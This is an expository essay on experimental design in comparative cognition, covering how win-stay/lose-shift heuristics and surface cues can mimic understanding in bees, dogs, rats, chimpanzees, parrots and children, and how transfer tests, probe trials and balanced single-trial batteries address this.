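Levine's method estimates the strength of each hypothesis over a block of problems. A subject may change its rule within a block, and a newer method follows such changes as they happen. Maggi, Hock and colleagues (2024), in *Tracking subjects’ strategies in behavioural choice experiments at trial resolution*, start with a list of rules and check every choice against each one. They enter x = 1 if the choice agrees with the rule and x = 0 if it does not. If the rule doesn't apply, as with win-stay after a loss, they leave its totals unchanged. For each rule they keep two running totals, s* for agreements and f* for disagreements:

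s*(t) = γ · s*(t − 1) + x(t)

f*(t) = γ · f*(t − 1) + 1 − x(t)

The factor γ is usually 0.9, so each new entry reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a tenth. The estimate for the rule is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s* and 1 + f*. Its curve shows how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is as the probability that the subject is using the rule. The curve peaks at s*/(s* + f*) and narrows as evidence builds.

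The method works because it gives old trials less weight. Suppose a girl points left 50 times and then switches to pointing right. With γ = 0.9, the estimate for "always left" drops below one half seven trials after the switch, compared with 51 trials under ordinary Bayesian updating (γ = 1). Maggi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated subject that changed its rule every 100 trials. With γ at about 0.9 or lower, the method detected each change within ten trials and identified the right rule on more than 88% of trials, while ordinary updating missed every change. With lower values of γ, the estimates respond faster but also fluctuate more.

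The true rule may not be on the list. With two options, if no listed rule gets an estimate above one half, the true one is missing. An estimate somewhat above one half may only mean that the listed rule overlaps with the true one. When the simulated subject was shifting sides after losses, the estimate for "alternate sides" reached about 0.75, because both rules predict a switch after a loss. Even an estimate near 1 cannot separate two rules that always predict the same choice. On repeated clock cards, reading the clock and returning to the rewarded card predict the same choice for most of the test.

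Maggi and colleagues applied the method to rats that had to learn either a side rule (go left) or a light rule (press the lit lever), which the experimenters later changed. The rats used win-stay and lose-shift independently, although researchers often treat them as two halves of one strategy. Before the rats had learned a rule, they were already shifting after losses based on the relevant feature, for example from an unlit lever to a lit one. Their use of win-stay changed only around the time they learned the rule. When the rule changed in the lever task, the rats soon began to shift based on the new feature after losses, while still staying based on the old feature after wins. A single score combining win-stay and lose-shift would not have shown this difference.

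Maggi and colleagues also found a case in which people seemed to have learned something but probably had not. Twenty volunteers chose between two pictures on a screen. In one pair, a certain picture usually won them a pound; in another, a certain picture usually lost them a pound. By the paper's criterion for learning, 13 people learned to choose the winning picture and 5 learned to avoid the losing one. But those five showed no sign of responding to the losing picture. Their choices fitted rules about whether a picture appeared at the top or bottom of the screen, which happened to keep them away from the loss on the last few trials. Maggi and colleagues conclude that nobody learned to avoid the loss. I think that is a little too firm, because the location rules were only weakly above chance and the analysis rests on five people, but the evidence that those five did learn is just as weak.

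### Bumblebees that stopped using what they knew

A subject may have the target capacity and still choose by a simple rule. MaBouDi, Solvi and Chittka (2020), in *Bumblebees Learn a Relational Rule but Switch to a Win-Stay/Lose-Switch Heuristic*, trained 18 bumblebees to choose by relative size. On each visit to a small arena, a bee found six discs on the wall, three showing a larger shape and three a smaller one. For ten bees, the larger shapes held sugar solution and the smaller ones bitter quinine, and for the other eight this was reversed. The shapes were circles, rectangles or crosses in three colours and three sizes, but each visit used only two sizes, so a medium shape was correct on some visits and wrong on others. The bee landed on any discs it chose until it was full, flew home, and came back to a new set. Each bee made 30 visits, or bouts.

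First and second choices within each bout changed differently, even though overall accuracy rose steadily to 70%, as if a bee were slowly learning relative size. First choices reached 72% correct in bouts 11 to 20, then fell to 54%, close to chance, in the last ten. Second choices were near chance for 20 bouts, then rose to 73%. A bee choosing by size should do well on its first choice, whereas one following win-stay, lose-shift within a bout has to guess first and improves only after it has tasted something.

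MaBouDi and colleagues then calculated how often the second choice was correct after a correct first choice and after a wrong one. The bee has already used up one disc, so five remain. After a correct first choice, two of the five hold sugar, so chance is 0.4; after a wrong one, three do, so chance is 0.6. In the last ten bouts, the bees did clearly better than chance in both cases.

They also built a probabilistic model in which each choice after the first depends only on whether the previous one was correct. The accuracy of the first choice and the probabilities of choosing correctly after a correct choice and after an incorrect one all come from the bees' data. The same two probabilities apply to every later choice until the simulated bee has found all three sugar discs. The model's accuracy was significantly lower than the bees' in the first 20 bouts but did not differ significantly from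 theirs in the last ten. With 18 bees, the lack of a significant difference is weak support on its own, and the contrast between early and late training is more convincing.

If the bees were choosing by size in bouts 11 to 20, their second choices should have improved along with their first, but on average they did not. MaBouDi and colleagues suggest that a bee that had just found sugar may have flown straight to a nearby disc without inspecting it. Their flight data are some evidence against this, since the bees tended to choose discs further away. The chance level may partly explain the result. A bee that makes 72% of its first choices correctly and then picks at random would get only about 46% of its second choices right, so a score near 50% is slightly above chance.

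After training, each bee had three tests in which every disc held plain water, so the outcome of one choice could not guide the next. One test used familiar shapes, one used a new shape (a star) and one used a new colour (yellow). In all three, the bees chose by relative size significantly more often than chance. Bees whose first choices were more accurate in bouts 11 to 20 tended to do better in the test with familiar shapes (correlation 0.58).

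The star test seems to me the most important of the three, because the bees had never seen a star. The tests showed only the largest and smallest sizes, and in training each of these had always been right or always been wrong for a given bee, so a bee could have done well on a familiar circle by remembering that circle.

In the test with familiar shapes, the bees were less accurate than at the end of training, but they were more accurate in the second half of the test than in the first. MaBouDi and colleagues think that the bees began with win-stay, lose-shift and went back to relative size when no sugar appeared. The improvement was not significant in the other two tests. The researchers suggest that the bees had given up relative size, although it worked, because win-stay, lose-shift took less effort. The number of choices per bout fell from 7.1 to 5.1 over training, where three is the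 minimum for finding all the sugar. But that number would also fall if the bees got better at the task, so it doesn't show that win-stay, lose-shift is easier to follow.

The water tests suggest that the bees had some grasp of relative size, but a record of only the last ten bouts would not have shown it. In those bouts, their first choices were at chance and their second choices followed the previous outcome. A response rule found in the record is evidence about how the subject chose on those trials, but it does not show that the subject lacks the capacity, especially when the rule earns just as much food.

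### Weaker tendencies in dogs and rats

Few animals follow the rule as closely as Harlow's trained monkeys did. Byrne, Bray and colleagues (2020), in *Evidence for Win-Stay-Lose-Shift in Puppies and Adult Dogs*, analysed the choices of 326 puppies and 323 adult dogs from an assistance-dog programme. An experimenter hid a treat under one of two cups behind a screen, and each dog had eight trials. The task was meant to check that dogs could not smell the treat, so they had no cue to its location, and overall they scored at chance.

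Of the dogs, 103 always went to the same side, 8 always alternated and one was right every time. The rest changed sides after 53% of losses and 39% of wins, with no difference between puppies and adults. The last outcome therefore had only a modest effect on their choices. A dog that strictly followed win-stay, lose-shift would change sides after every loss and never after a win. These averages don't establish Byrne and colleagues' conclusion that most dogs use the rule, because a minority following it closely could produce them while the others guessed.

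Every dog had the same order of correct sides: right, right, left, right, left, left, right, left. A dog that strictly followed the rule by side would average only 2.5 out of 8, because the correct side repeats just twice. The dogs averaged 2.19 correct on the first four trials, which is above chance, and 1.75 on the last four, which is below it. The right-hand cup was correct three times in the first half and once in the second, so dogs that chose it 60% of the time would average 2.2 and then 1.8. A mild side preference could account for this drop, though it would produce very little of the difference between wins and losses. Byrne and colleagues name the fixed order as a limitation.

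Rats' tendency to shift to another feeder after a loss can interfere with tests of quite different things. In the main experiment of *The Memory Trace Supporting Lose-Shift Responding Decays Rapidly after Reward Omission*, 98 rats chose between two feeders while a computer used patterns in their choices to predict the next one and put the sugar water in the other feeder. The best a rat could do was choose at random, but the rats shifted after 69% of losses. They stayed after 52% of wins, which is about chance. In the group of 17 rats described earlier, the habit did not weaken over 16 sessions, although it reduced their rewards. Two losses in a row at the same feeder did not make rats more likely to shift than one loss did, which is hard to explain if each loss lowers the value they place on the feeder.

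The tendency to shift after a loss faded within about seven seconds. When the experimenters lengthened the barrier between the feeders and the starting point, the rats took longer to begin the next trial and shifted less often, by about the amount the earlier timings predicted. They also earned more rewards, because the longer walk made their choices harder for the computer to predict.

A drug or a stressful experience that changes how fast rats move could alter their scores in the same way. If shifting after a loss helps on a task, a drug that makes rats start the next trial sooner will raise their scores, and the experimenter may mistake this for better learning or memory. The experimenter can check for this by comparing treated and untreated rats on trials with similar waiting times.

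## Running a transfer test

A trial-by-trial record cannot distinguish between two rules that always lead to the same choice, so the tester has to change the problems. A transfer test replaces the cues that worked in training, and a rule tied to those cues should then fail.

Suppose the parent has trained two girls on the original clock cards, one who reads the hands and one who follows the long-hand rule. Both would keep passing on those cards. The parent then brings out 20 new pairs in which both cards show a half hour, and shows each pair once. The girl who follows the rule has to guess, so a score of 15 or more is about 45 times as likely from the girl who reads the hands as from her.

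But suppose the parent makes only two new pairs, shows each one ten times and keeps handing out raisins. The long hand is still no help, but the second girl can now use win-stay, lose-shift, which earns her 19 out of 20 on average and never fewer than 18. She has learned two new answers, but a parent who sees no drop from her training score may conclude that her skill carried over to the new cards.

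Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, calls the general method triangulation. The tester pairs the property of interest with one observable feature in training and with a different one in the transfer test. If the subject behaves the same way in both, and the most plausible link between the two features is that both indicate the property, then the subject is probably responding to the property. Each stage alone is open to a simple explanation, but the same simple explanation should not fit both. The tester still has to check for a cue present in both stages, because such a cue would produce the same transfer as understanding.

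### The knower and the guesser

In 1978 the psychologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff asked whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, meaning whether they think of others as seeing, knowing and wanting things. Povinelli, Nelson and Boysen tried to answer part of this question in 1990 with a transfer test, which Heyes describes. The test was meant to show whether chimpanzees could choose an adviser by what that person had seen.

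Four chimpanzees took part, one at a time. Each trial began with a chimpanzee and two trainers in a room. One trainer, the Guesser, left the room. The other, the Knower, put food in one of four containers behind a screen, so that the chimpanzee could see who was hiding the food but not where it went. The Guesser came back, someone removed the screen, and each trainer pointed to a container. The Knower pointed to the one with the food and the Guesser to one of the other three, picked at random. The chimpanzee could search one container and keep what it found. If it always searched one of the two containers the trainers pointed to but ignored who was pointing, it would find food half the time.

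Accounts differ on how many of the four animals learned to follow the Knower. Heyes writes that two quickly came to choose the Knower's container more often than the Guesser's. Others say that three did, after hundreds of trials. Both counts can be right if the third animal learned slowly. If the fourth never learned the task, it had no preference to carry over, so its later trials could not test transfer.

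A chimpanzee could learn this first task without any concept of seeing or knowing. It could follow the person who handled the food or the person who stayed in the room, or avoid the person who had just come through the door. The transfer stage removed all three cues. A third trainer hid the food while the Knower and the Guesser both stayed in the room, and the Guesser had a paper bag over his head. The chimpanzees had 30 of these trials, and as before they got the food if they chose the Knower's container.

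Each chimpanzee's average score over these 30 trials was about the same as over the last 50 training trials. Povinelli, Nelson and Boysen took this as a sign that chimpanzees were "modelling the visual perspectives of others". If the animals had relied on who handled the food or who left the room, they should have scored at chance, but their averages over the 30 trials were above it.

The test was weak because its 30 trials repeated one problem and rewarded each right answer. Choosing the trainer without the bag was correct every time. An animal that guessed on the first five trials and then chose correctly on 80% of the other 25 would average 75% overall, which would look like perfect transfer from a training score of 75%. In 1994 Povinelli reexamined the early trials and reported that the chimpanzees had chosen at random for the first five and preferred the Knower only later. Heyes concludes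 that they had probably learned during the test to discriminate between trainers with bags and trainers without. Povinelli and his colleagues have since accepted that the experiment is not compelling evidence that chimpanzees connect seeing with knowing.

The early trials are better evidence against the original conclusion than evidence that the chimpanzees lacked understanding. There were only 20 of these trials, five for each of four animals. Even if the chimpanzees had followed the Knower 70% of the time from the start, a binomial test on 20 trials would have had a 58% chance of failing to detect it. The bag may also have been a poor way to show a chimpanzee that someone cannot see. In experiments that Povinelli and Eddy published in 1996, chimpanzees begging for food from one of two trainers preferred a trainer facing them to one with his back turned. But at first they showed no preference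 between a trainer with a bucket over his head and one who held a bucket elsewhere.

Other researchers later repeated the experiment with this in mind. Their Guesser turned his back while the food was hidden, and the animals did not get hundreds of training trials to learn whom to follow. Eight chimpanzees chose between two bowls. The Knower hid the food and then looked at the correct bowl, while the Guesser looked at the wrong one or at the ceiling. Two chimpanzees, both raised by people from infancy, chose correctly on 49 and 56 of 64 trials. The other six did not do reliably better than chance.

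The researchers then gave the two successful animals 48 more trials each, in which a third person hid the food while the Knower watched and the Guesser faced away. They got 25 and 24 right. No other chimpanzees were tested with a third person hiding the food. The two animals' drop from 77% and 88% to about 50% suggests that they had been following the person who hid the food or the one who pushed the bowls towards them, since the Knower had done both in the earlier trials. They did not learn a new rule during the 48 trials either, although they got food whenever they chose correctly.

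In 1992, Povinelli and deBlois found that four-year-olds did better than three-year-olds at a similar game. Heyes points out that the children who consistently chose the Knower were no more likely than the rest to answer correctly when asked what the Guesser could see after leaving the room. The improvement with age therefore may not reflect a growing understanding of what others know, and even children may follow the right adviser without thinking about what the adviser saw.

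A related experiment with rhesus monkeys is hard to compare with the chimpanzee one because, in the monkeys' version, the Knower walked around the room after hiding the food. The monkeys never came to prefer the Knower, but they may have forgotten which trainer had hidden the food. The result therefore may not mean that apes grasp something about knowledge that monkeys do not.

### Scoring only the first trial

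The simplest fix is to count only the first trial of each transfer problem. This takes no extra work but leaves very little data. Four chimpanzees with one transfer problem provide only four choices, one too few to reach the 0.05 threshold even if all four are correct, so the tester needs more subjects or more problems.

An animal may also fail a first trial because it does not yet realise that the task calls for a capacity it has. Heyes raises this possibility about the begging experiments. In a transfer test, the change itself may also affect its performance. A chimpanzee that has followed the Knower for weeks and then finds a man with a paper bag on his head may hesitate because of the bag, or test whether the old arrangement still holds. A low score on first trials is therefore weaker evidence than a high one.

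### Probe trials

A probe trial is a test trial on which the reward does not depend on the choice. The water tests in MaBouDi and colleagues' bumblebee experiment were probe trials, because no disc held sugar. For the knower and guesser experiment, Heyes recommends rewarding the chimpanzee on every probe trial or on none, whichever container it picks. The animal then cannot learn from the food that one adviser is better, so the experimenter can collect several trials from each animal instead of one.

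Several commentators on the article, Pepperberg among them, warned that only the first probe might be informative, because after it the animals may simply repeat their choice or alternate. Suppose a chimpanzee that knows nothing about seeing follows win-stay, lose-shift through ten probes, each with a bagged and an unbagged adviser, and every choice brings food. It will repeat its first choice on the other nine probes, so it will score ten if it happens to start with the unbagged adviser and zero if it starts with the bagged one. Half of all such chimpanzees would therefore score a perfect ten, which would look like strong evidence of understanding because an animal guessing on every probe does this only about once in 1,000 attempts.

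If no choice on a probe brings food, the same chimpanzee switches adviser each time and scores exactly five. Withholding the reward therefore guards better against a false pass from this rule, but an animal that is never rewarded on a certain kind of trial may stop making an effort. If the tester does reward every probe, it helps to test several animals and look at their scores separately, because a mixture of tens and zeros would suggest win-stay, lose-shift.

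Experimenters usually scatter probes among ordinary training trials to keep the subject interested. The tester can then also compare the two kinds of trial on the same day. If the score on ordinary trials has fallen too, the animal may only be tired. The intervening trials also make it harder for the animal to remember what happened on the last probe. But Gray and Russell, in another of the commentaries, worried that probes might make the whole training phase confusing. An animal also has no reason to try hard on a probe, since carelessness there has no consequences for it. Heyes suspects that the chimpanzees in the begging experiments neglected the difficult trials and collected their rewards on the easier ones around them, and the incentive to try is even weaker on probes.

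Kamawar and Olson, two of the commentators, tried probes on 24 children aged three to six. A toy bear and a toy lion advised each child where to look for a sticker in one of four boxes. Four probes were mixed in with the ordinary trials, and in these one toy wore opaque sunglasses. Half the children got a sticker on every probe and half on none, whatever they chose. The pass mark was three correct choices out of four. No three-year-old reached it, but about half of the older children did. Kamawar and Olson also gave the children standard tests of theory of mind, and only about half of those who passed them also passed the probes. They concluded that the probe task demanded too much.

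The pass mark makes this result hard to interpret. A child who guesses between the two toys has a 0.31 probability of getting three or four right. For a child who follows the correct toy 85% of the time, the probability is 0.89, so this child is less than three times as likely to pass as one who guesses. Adding probes would increase this ratio, but each one gives the child another chance to notice that the choice does not affect the sticker.

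### Comparing how fast two groups learn

In another design, the subjects can learn during the test, and the tester measures how fast they learn. The tester trains them all in the same way, divides them into two groups and introduces the new cues. The tester then rewards one group, which Heyes calls Group Direct, for the choice that the target capacity would favour, and the other, Group Reverse, for the opposite choice. If the subjects bring the capacity with them from training, Group Direct should learn faster.

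With clock cards, the parent would train a class of girls, then show them new cards and name a time to find. Half the girls would get a raisin for pointing to the card that shows that time, and the other half for pointing to the card that doesn't. Girls who cannot read clocks would find both versions equally hard, while girls who can would start well in the first and badly in the second.

Suppose that every girl's probability of error shrinks by 10% with each trial, and that each group has 30 trials. Girls who carry over nothing useful from training start with an error probability of 0.5 and make 4.8 errors on average in either group. Girls who can read clocks start at 0.2 in Group Direct and average 1.9 errors, while those in Group Reverse start at 0.8 and average 7.7. By the last trial, all of the girls are nearly perfect. Learning during the test, which spoiled the 1990 experiment, now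 happens in both groups and cannot by itself produce a difference between them. The subjects also have a reason to try on every trial.

The design needs more subjects, because each one can serve in only one group. With two or three chimpanzees per group, one slow learner could create or hide a difference between the groups. The tester must also make sure that the subjects don't already like or dislike one of the new cues. Heyes had in mind see-through and opaque goggles that the chimpanzees had already tried on, and an animal that had disliked the opaque pair might avoid anyone wearing it. Zentall proposed adding two control groups without that experience, which would roughly double the number of animals again.

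Csibra found a more interesting flaw in the original plan for Group Direct, in which the adviser who could not see always pointed to the empty container. Nobody can be wrong every time without knowing where the food is. A chimpanzee that understood seeing might therefore conclude that this adviser had some other source of information and that seeing was irrelevant, and it would then do worse than the plan predicted. Heyes called this a howler and changed the procedure so that this adviser points at random. In Group Reverse, the adviser who could not see still has to be right every time, which is just as odd, but in that group the oddity should slow the animal down, as the plan requires. She recommended trying the revised group comparison before the version with probes.

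### Can training itself teach the rule?

All of these repairs keep the long training before the test. Juan Carlos Gómez, in a commentary published with Heyes's article, thinks the training is the mistake. During hundreds of trials, an animal may learn associations the experimenter did not foresee. For instance, an adviser who watches the food also turns his head and body towards it, and these are larger and easier cues than his eyes. If these cues remain in the test, the animal can pass by using them. If the experimenter removes them, an animal used to a mechanical routine may respond at random, even if it would recognise in ordinary life that someone hadn't seen the food. Removing the larger cues from training as well would require even more training in an even stranger situation. Gómez concludes that such experiments can train animals out of the capacity they are meant to detect and so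 underestimate it.

He points out that nobody trains children for the standard tests of false belief. They get the question only once. His alternative likewise relies on something the animal does without training. Two padlocked boxes stand in front of its cage, and the keys are in a separate container. A caterer comes in, takes the keys, locks food in one box, returns the keys and leaves. Then a second person, the giver, enters and waits. When the animal points to a box, the giver fetches the keys, opens it and hands over the food.

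After several rounds of this, the caterer hides the keys in a new place before leaving. An animal that realises the giver doesn't know about the move should point to the keys as well as to the food. In control trials the giver watches the move or makes it himself, so the animal has no need to point to the keys, even though they are in an unusual place.

An orangutan named Dona failed all six critical trials. Gómez then ran a version in which a stranger came in and moved the keys after the caterer had gone, and she responded correctly on all seven trials. He acknowledges that she may have learned from her failures, because each time she had watched the giver look for the keys in the wrong place. The 1990 experiment has much the same problem. Gómez also mentions a language-trained chimpanzee that, according to Whiten, passed a modified version from the first trial. That is better evidence,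 though it comes from a single animal with an unusual upbringing.

Heyes agrees that an animal may settle on an easy cue such as the direction of the head, but she sees no reason why this should happen in a laboratory and not in ordinary life. Her remedy is to train on several problems in which the easy cues change while the relevant one stays reliable. (Gómez could reply that this means even more training.)

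She also doubts that the key test avoids learning. If the animal points to the key container on the ordinary trials, it can learn that pointing to wherever the keys are brings food. A record of those trials would show whether it had pointed there. If it does not point to the container, she asks why it should take the giver to be ignorant only when the keys have moved, since he is out of the room whenever the caterer handles them. This part of her reply is weaker, because the giver has found the keys in the same container every time, so an animal could reasonably expect him to look there again and to be wrong only after a move.

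The choice between the two approaches depends partly on which error worries the tester more. A trained animal may pass by using an unintended cue it found during training. An untrained animal may fail because it didn't realise what it was supposed to do, or pass because of earlier contact with people that nobody recorded.

### Parrots, trays and gaps

Similar problems arise in tests of physical understanding. In *Transfer of physical understanding in a non-tool-using parrot* (2016), van Horik and Emery tested four red-shouldered macaws and four black-headed caiques. A bird had one pull per trial and could choose either of two strings, each with a tray of food at the far end. In front of each tray was a gap, and only one tray could fit through its gap. In the Gaps task, both trays were 60 mm wide, while one gap was 70 mm wide and the other 50 mm. In the Trays task, both gaps were 65 mm wide,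 while one tray was 55 mm wide and the other 75 mm.

Half the birds began with each task. A bird that learned its first task moved on to the other as a transfer test. To pass either one, it had to choose correctly seven times in a row, or nine times out of ten, within a block of ten trials. It had up to 200 trials to do this on the first task and 100 on the transfer task. The names with numbers belong to macaws and the others to caiques:

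| Bird | First task | Errors / trials on first task | Errors / trials on transfer task | First transfer trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 2 | Trays | 20 / 47 | 33 / 100, failed | Right |
| No. 4 | Trays | 20 / 45 | 21 / 68 | Right |
| Green | Trays | 64 / 134 | 51 / 100, failed | Wrong |
| Red | Trays | 57 / 133 | 0 / 9 | Right |
| No. 5 | Gaps | 24 / 67 | 11 / 38 | Right |
| Gold | Gaps | 10 / 32 | 20 / 46 | Right |
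| No. 8 | Gaps | 90 / 200, failed | – | – |
| Purple | Gaps | 93 / 200, failed | – | – |

Six birds learned their first task, and four of them passed the transfer task. Learning the second task from scratch is a good explanation of this result, because the birds got food for correct choices throughout and only had to reach the criterion at some point in 100 trials. Luck is not a good explanation. Van Horik and Emery calculate that a guessing bird has a 2% chance of meeting the criterion in any one block of ten trials. Over ten blocks, this adds up to about 21%, but four or more passes among six guessing birds would still be improbable, at about 2%.

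The criterion also produced odd results. Gold passed after choosing correctly on 26 of 46 trials, or 57%. No. 2 chose correctly on 67 of 100 trials, far above chance, but failed because its correct choices never came close enough together.

If the first task taught the birds something that helped with the second, they should have found a task easier when it came second. There is little sign of this for the Gaps task. Two of the four birds that started with it succeeded, after 32 and 67 trials, and two of the four that did it after the Trays task succeeded, after 9 and 68. The four birds that started with the Trays task took 45 to 134 trials to learn it, while the two that did it second took 38 and 46. But those two had already proved to be good learners, because only birds that passed the Gaps task went on to the Trays task.

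Five of the six birds chose correctly on their first transfer trial, before they had received any reward on the new task. Six birds guessing at random would do at least this well with probability 0.11, so the result is encouraging but not significant. One of the five, No. 2, later failed.

That leaves Red, a caique that needed 133 trials for its first task, then got the first nine trials of the transfer task right and made its only error on the tenth. A guesser would get at least nine out of ten right about once in 93 attempts, and the probability that at least one of six guessers would do so is about 6%. Red's score probably wasn't luck, although it is less remarkable in a group of six than it would be alone. A habit of picking the smaller thing cannot explain the score either, because the smaller tray was correct in the Trays task but the smaller gap was wrong in the Gaps task.

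Van Horik and Emery point out a different visual rule that does work in both tasks. A tray that is wider than its gap is partly hidden behind the barrier, while a tray that fits is in full view. A bird that learned to pull the string of the fully visible tray would make no errors on either task, whether or not it understood that wide things do not fit through narrow gaps. The barriers were only 50 mm high and the birds could see over them, but the difference in visibility may still have been enough to guide their choices.

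The other birds seem to have learned something narrower, perhaps to choose the small tray in one task and the large gap in the other without comparing the two widths. van Horik and Emery tested the four successful birds again on ten trials of their first task. No. 4 and Red, which had started with the trays, got all ten right. No. 5 and Gold, which had started with the gaps, got five and seven. A bird that judged whether a tray would fit should have had no trouble returning to the gaps, but one that had just learned to attend to trays might well have struggled.

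The paper's title therefore rests on one bird, Red. Red's performance did carry over to a new task, so "transfer" is a fair description. "Physical understanding" goes further than the evidence, since the visible-tray rule predicts the same choices. For future experiments, van Horik and Emery suggest placing the tray that does not fit further behind its gap, so that the bird sees an equal amount of each tray. A bird that relied on visibility would then have to guess, while one that compared the widths would still pull the tray that fits.

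## Building a battery of problems given once each

Most of the transfer tests in the previous section repeated a single new problem. The chimpanzees had 30 trials with the same bagged trainer, and the macaws and caiques had up to 100 with the same pair of trays or gaps. But a claim that a subject can read clocks, or judge whether a tray will fit, is also about problems it has never seen, and one problem is a very small sample of them. In a *single-trial battery*, the tester gives many different problems once each. The problems share the relation that determines the correct answer and differ in as many other ways as possible.

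### Why problems count for more than trials

Suppose a girl cannot read clocks but has a favourite card in every pair, perhaps because she likes its colour, and points to it 85% of the time. She gets no raisins or comments on her choices, so she learns nothing during the test. In half the pairs, her favourite happens to be the correct card.

If the parent shows her three pairs ten times each, all three of her favourites are correct one time in eight, and in that case she averages 25.5 out of 30. Overall, she reaches the pass mark of 20 with probability 0.24, about five times as often as a girl who guesses blindly. If the parent instead shows her 30 different pairs once each, her correct and incorrect favourites tend to balance out, and she passes with probability 0.049, the same as the guesser.

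Statisticians describe this kind of clustering with the intracluster correlation, r:

r = variance between problems ÷ (variance between problems + variance within problems)

If r is 0, a correct answer on one trial of a pair is no guide to her other answers on that pair. If r is 1, her answers to a pair are either all right or all wrong. The girl with favourites has an r of about 0.5. For k problems of m trials each, the number of independent trials that would be equally informative is

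effective sample size = km / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With k = 3, m = 10 and r = 0.5, this is 30/5.5, so her 30 trials are worth about 5.5. Showing each pair 100 times would raise the figure only to 5.9, and no amount of repetition could raise it above k/r, which is 6. Spreading the same 30 trials over more problems helps much more:

| Problems × trials | Effective sample size if r = 0.2 | Effective sample size if r = 0.5 |
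|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10 | 10.7 | 5.5 |
| 5 × 6 | 15 | 8.6 |
| 10 × 3 | 21.4 | 15 |
| 15 × 2 | 25 | 20 |
| 30 × 1 | 30 | 30 |

Medical researchers use the same formula for patients who share a doctor. *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?* (Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce, 2004) gives the example of a trial with four doctors and 32 patients each. With an r of only 0.017, the 128 patients give as much information as 84 independent patients. To reach the usual standard of statistical power, the investigator would need almost 320 patients from four doctors, but only 160 from 16 doctors.

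A tester usually has to estimate r from a pilot study. Killip and colleagues put typical values in human studies at 0.01 to 0.02, but one girl's answers to one pair of cards are likely to be much more alike than different patients' answers. The formula also assumes that any two trials of a problem are equally related. This isn't true if a girl follows win-stay, lose-shift, because she guesses only on the first trial.

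Thirty different problems can still form clusters. If the parent draws three pairs and makes ten versions of each by changing the colour of the card, a girl who happens to know one of the times will get ten answers right. The formula then applies to the three families of cards rather than the thirty problems. It also applies to subjects, so a claim about children in general needs many children, however many problems each one answers.

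### Thirty problems, one trial each

When every pair appears only once, a girl who follows win-stay, lose-shift never sees a rewarded card again, so she has to guess on every problem and will average 15 correct out of 30. She could still apply the rule to something that recurs, such as the side of the table, so the parent should again make the correct side repeat about as often as it changes.

The pass mark of 20 now works much better than in the earlier test with three pairs of ten trials, where a follower of win-stay, lose-shift always reached it. A guesser now reaches it 4.9% of the time. A girl who reads clocks with 80% accuracy reaches it 97% of the time, about 20 times as often.

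The number of problems needed depends on how accurate the tester expects a capable subject to be. The table gives the lowest pass mark that a guesser reaches less than 5% of the time:

| Problems | Pass mark | Guesser passes | Subject right 70% of the time passes | Subject right 80% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | none | – | – | – |
| 5 | 5 | 3.1% | 17% | 33% |
| 10 | 9 | 1.1% | 15% | 38% |
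| 20 | 15 | 2.1% | 42% | 80% |
| 30 | 20 | 4.9% | 73% | 97% |
| 50 | 32 | 3.2% | 86% | above 99% |

Three problems are too few for even a perfect score to count as a pass, because a guesser gets all three right with probability 0.125. With five, a subject must get every problem right to pass, so one that is right 80% of the time would still fail about two times out of three. Failing such a short battery is very weak evidence that the subject lacks the capacity. Ten problems are hardly better than five, because a guesser gets at least 8 right with probability 0.055, which is just above the threshold, so the subject needs 9.

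### When a surface feature goes with the answer

Giving each problem only once removes the advantage of remembering answers, but a child can still benefit from following a cue. Suppose the long hand points down on the correct card in 70% of the problems and on the wrong card in the rest. If the parent draws the 30 problems at random from a large stock like this, a girl who always picks the card with the long hand pointing down passes about 73% of the time. If the parent instead uses a fixed set in which that rule gives the correct card on exactly 21 of the 30 problems, she scores 21 and passes every time.

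The parent may not have noticed the feature, and leaving features to chance is risky. If ten irrelevant features, such as the colour of the card and the thickness of the hands, were each assigned by a separate coin toss on every problem, a given feature would have about a 10% chance of going with the correct card at least 20 times or at most 10 times. The chance of this happening to at least one of the ten is about 65%. A girl who consistently followed or avoided that feature would pass.

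Some features go with the correct answer on every problem. *Issues in the Comparative Cognition of Abstract-Concept Learning* (Katz, Wright and Bodily, 2007) reviews experiments in which pigeons reported whether the pictures in an array were the same or different. In one series, with arrays of up to 16 small pictures, the birds responded "different" less often as the number of different pictures fell, as if they were judging how varied the array looked. When the experimenters cut the arrays to two pictures, the pigeons either dropped to chance or responded "same". In another series, the pigeons looked for one picture that differed from the rest, and their accuracy fell from 81.5% with six pictures to 74.7% with three, apparently because the odd one stood out less. Using new pictures in every array would not have exposed either habit, because a mixed array looks varied whatever pictures it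 contains.

### Balancing features and adding conflict items

To fix this, the tester lists the features that a subject might follow, then arranges the battery so that each feature goes with the correct answer on half the problems and with a wrong answer on the other half. For the long hand, the parent can show one half-hour card and one full-hour card in every pair, asking for the half hour on 15 pairs and the full hour on the other 15. When the parent asks for the full hour, following the long-hand rule leads to the wrong card, while reading the clock leads to the right one. A problem on which a response rule and the target capacity give opposite answers is called a *conflict item*.

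The tester should report the score on conflict items separately. These are the expected scores of four girls, one of whom sometimes reads the clock and sometimes just looks for the long hand:

| Subject | 15 problems where the rule is right | 15 conflict items | Total out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Follows the long hand | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Reads clocks, 80% right | 12 | 12 | 24 |
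| Follows the long hand half the time, otherwise reads clocks | 13.5 | 6 | 19.5 |

The first two girls have the same total but very different scores on conflict items. The fourth girl will pass about as often as she fails, and we could not tell why from her total alone. If w is the share of problems on which a subject follows the feature and a is the subject's accuracy on the others, the share correct is w + (1 − w)a on items where the rule is right and (1 − w)a on conflict items. The difference between the two is w. For the fourth girl, w = 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and her accuracy in reading clocks is a = 0.4/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8. With only 15 problems of each kind, this estimate of w has a standard error of about 0.15.

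A small set of conflict items is also hard to pass if the tester requires a significant score on that set alone. The pass mark is then 12 out of 15, which a girl who reads clocks with 80% accuracy reaches only 65% of the time. Showing that she isn't following the long hand is much easier, because a strict follower would get none of the conflict items right, and she gets fewer than 8 right only about once in 240 attempts.

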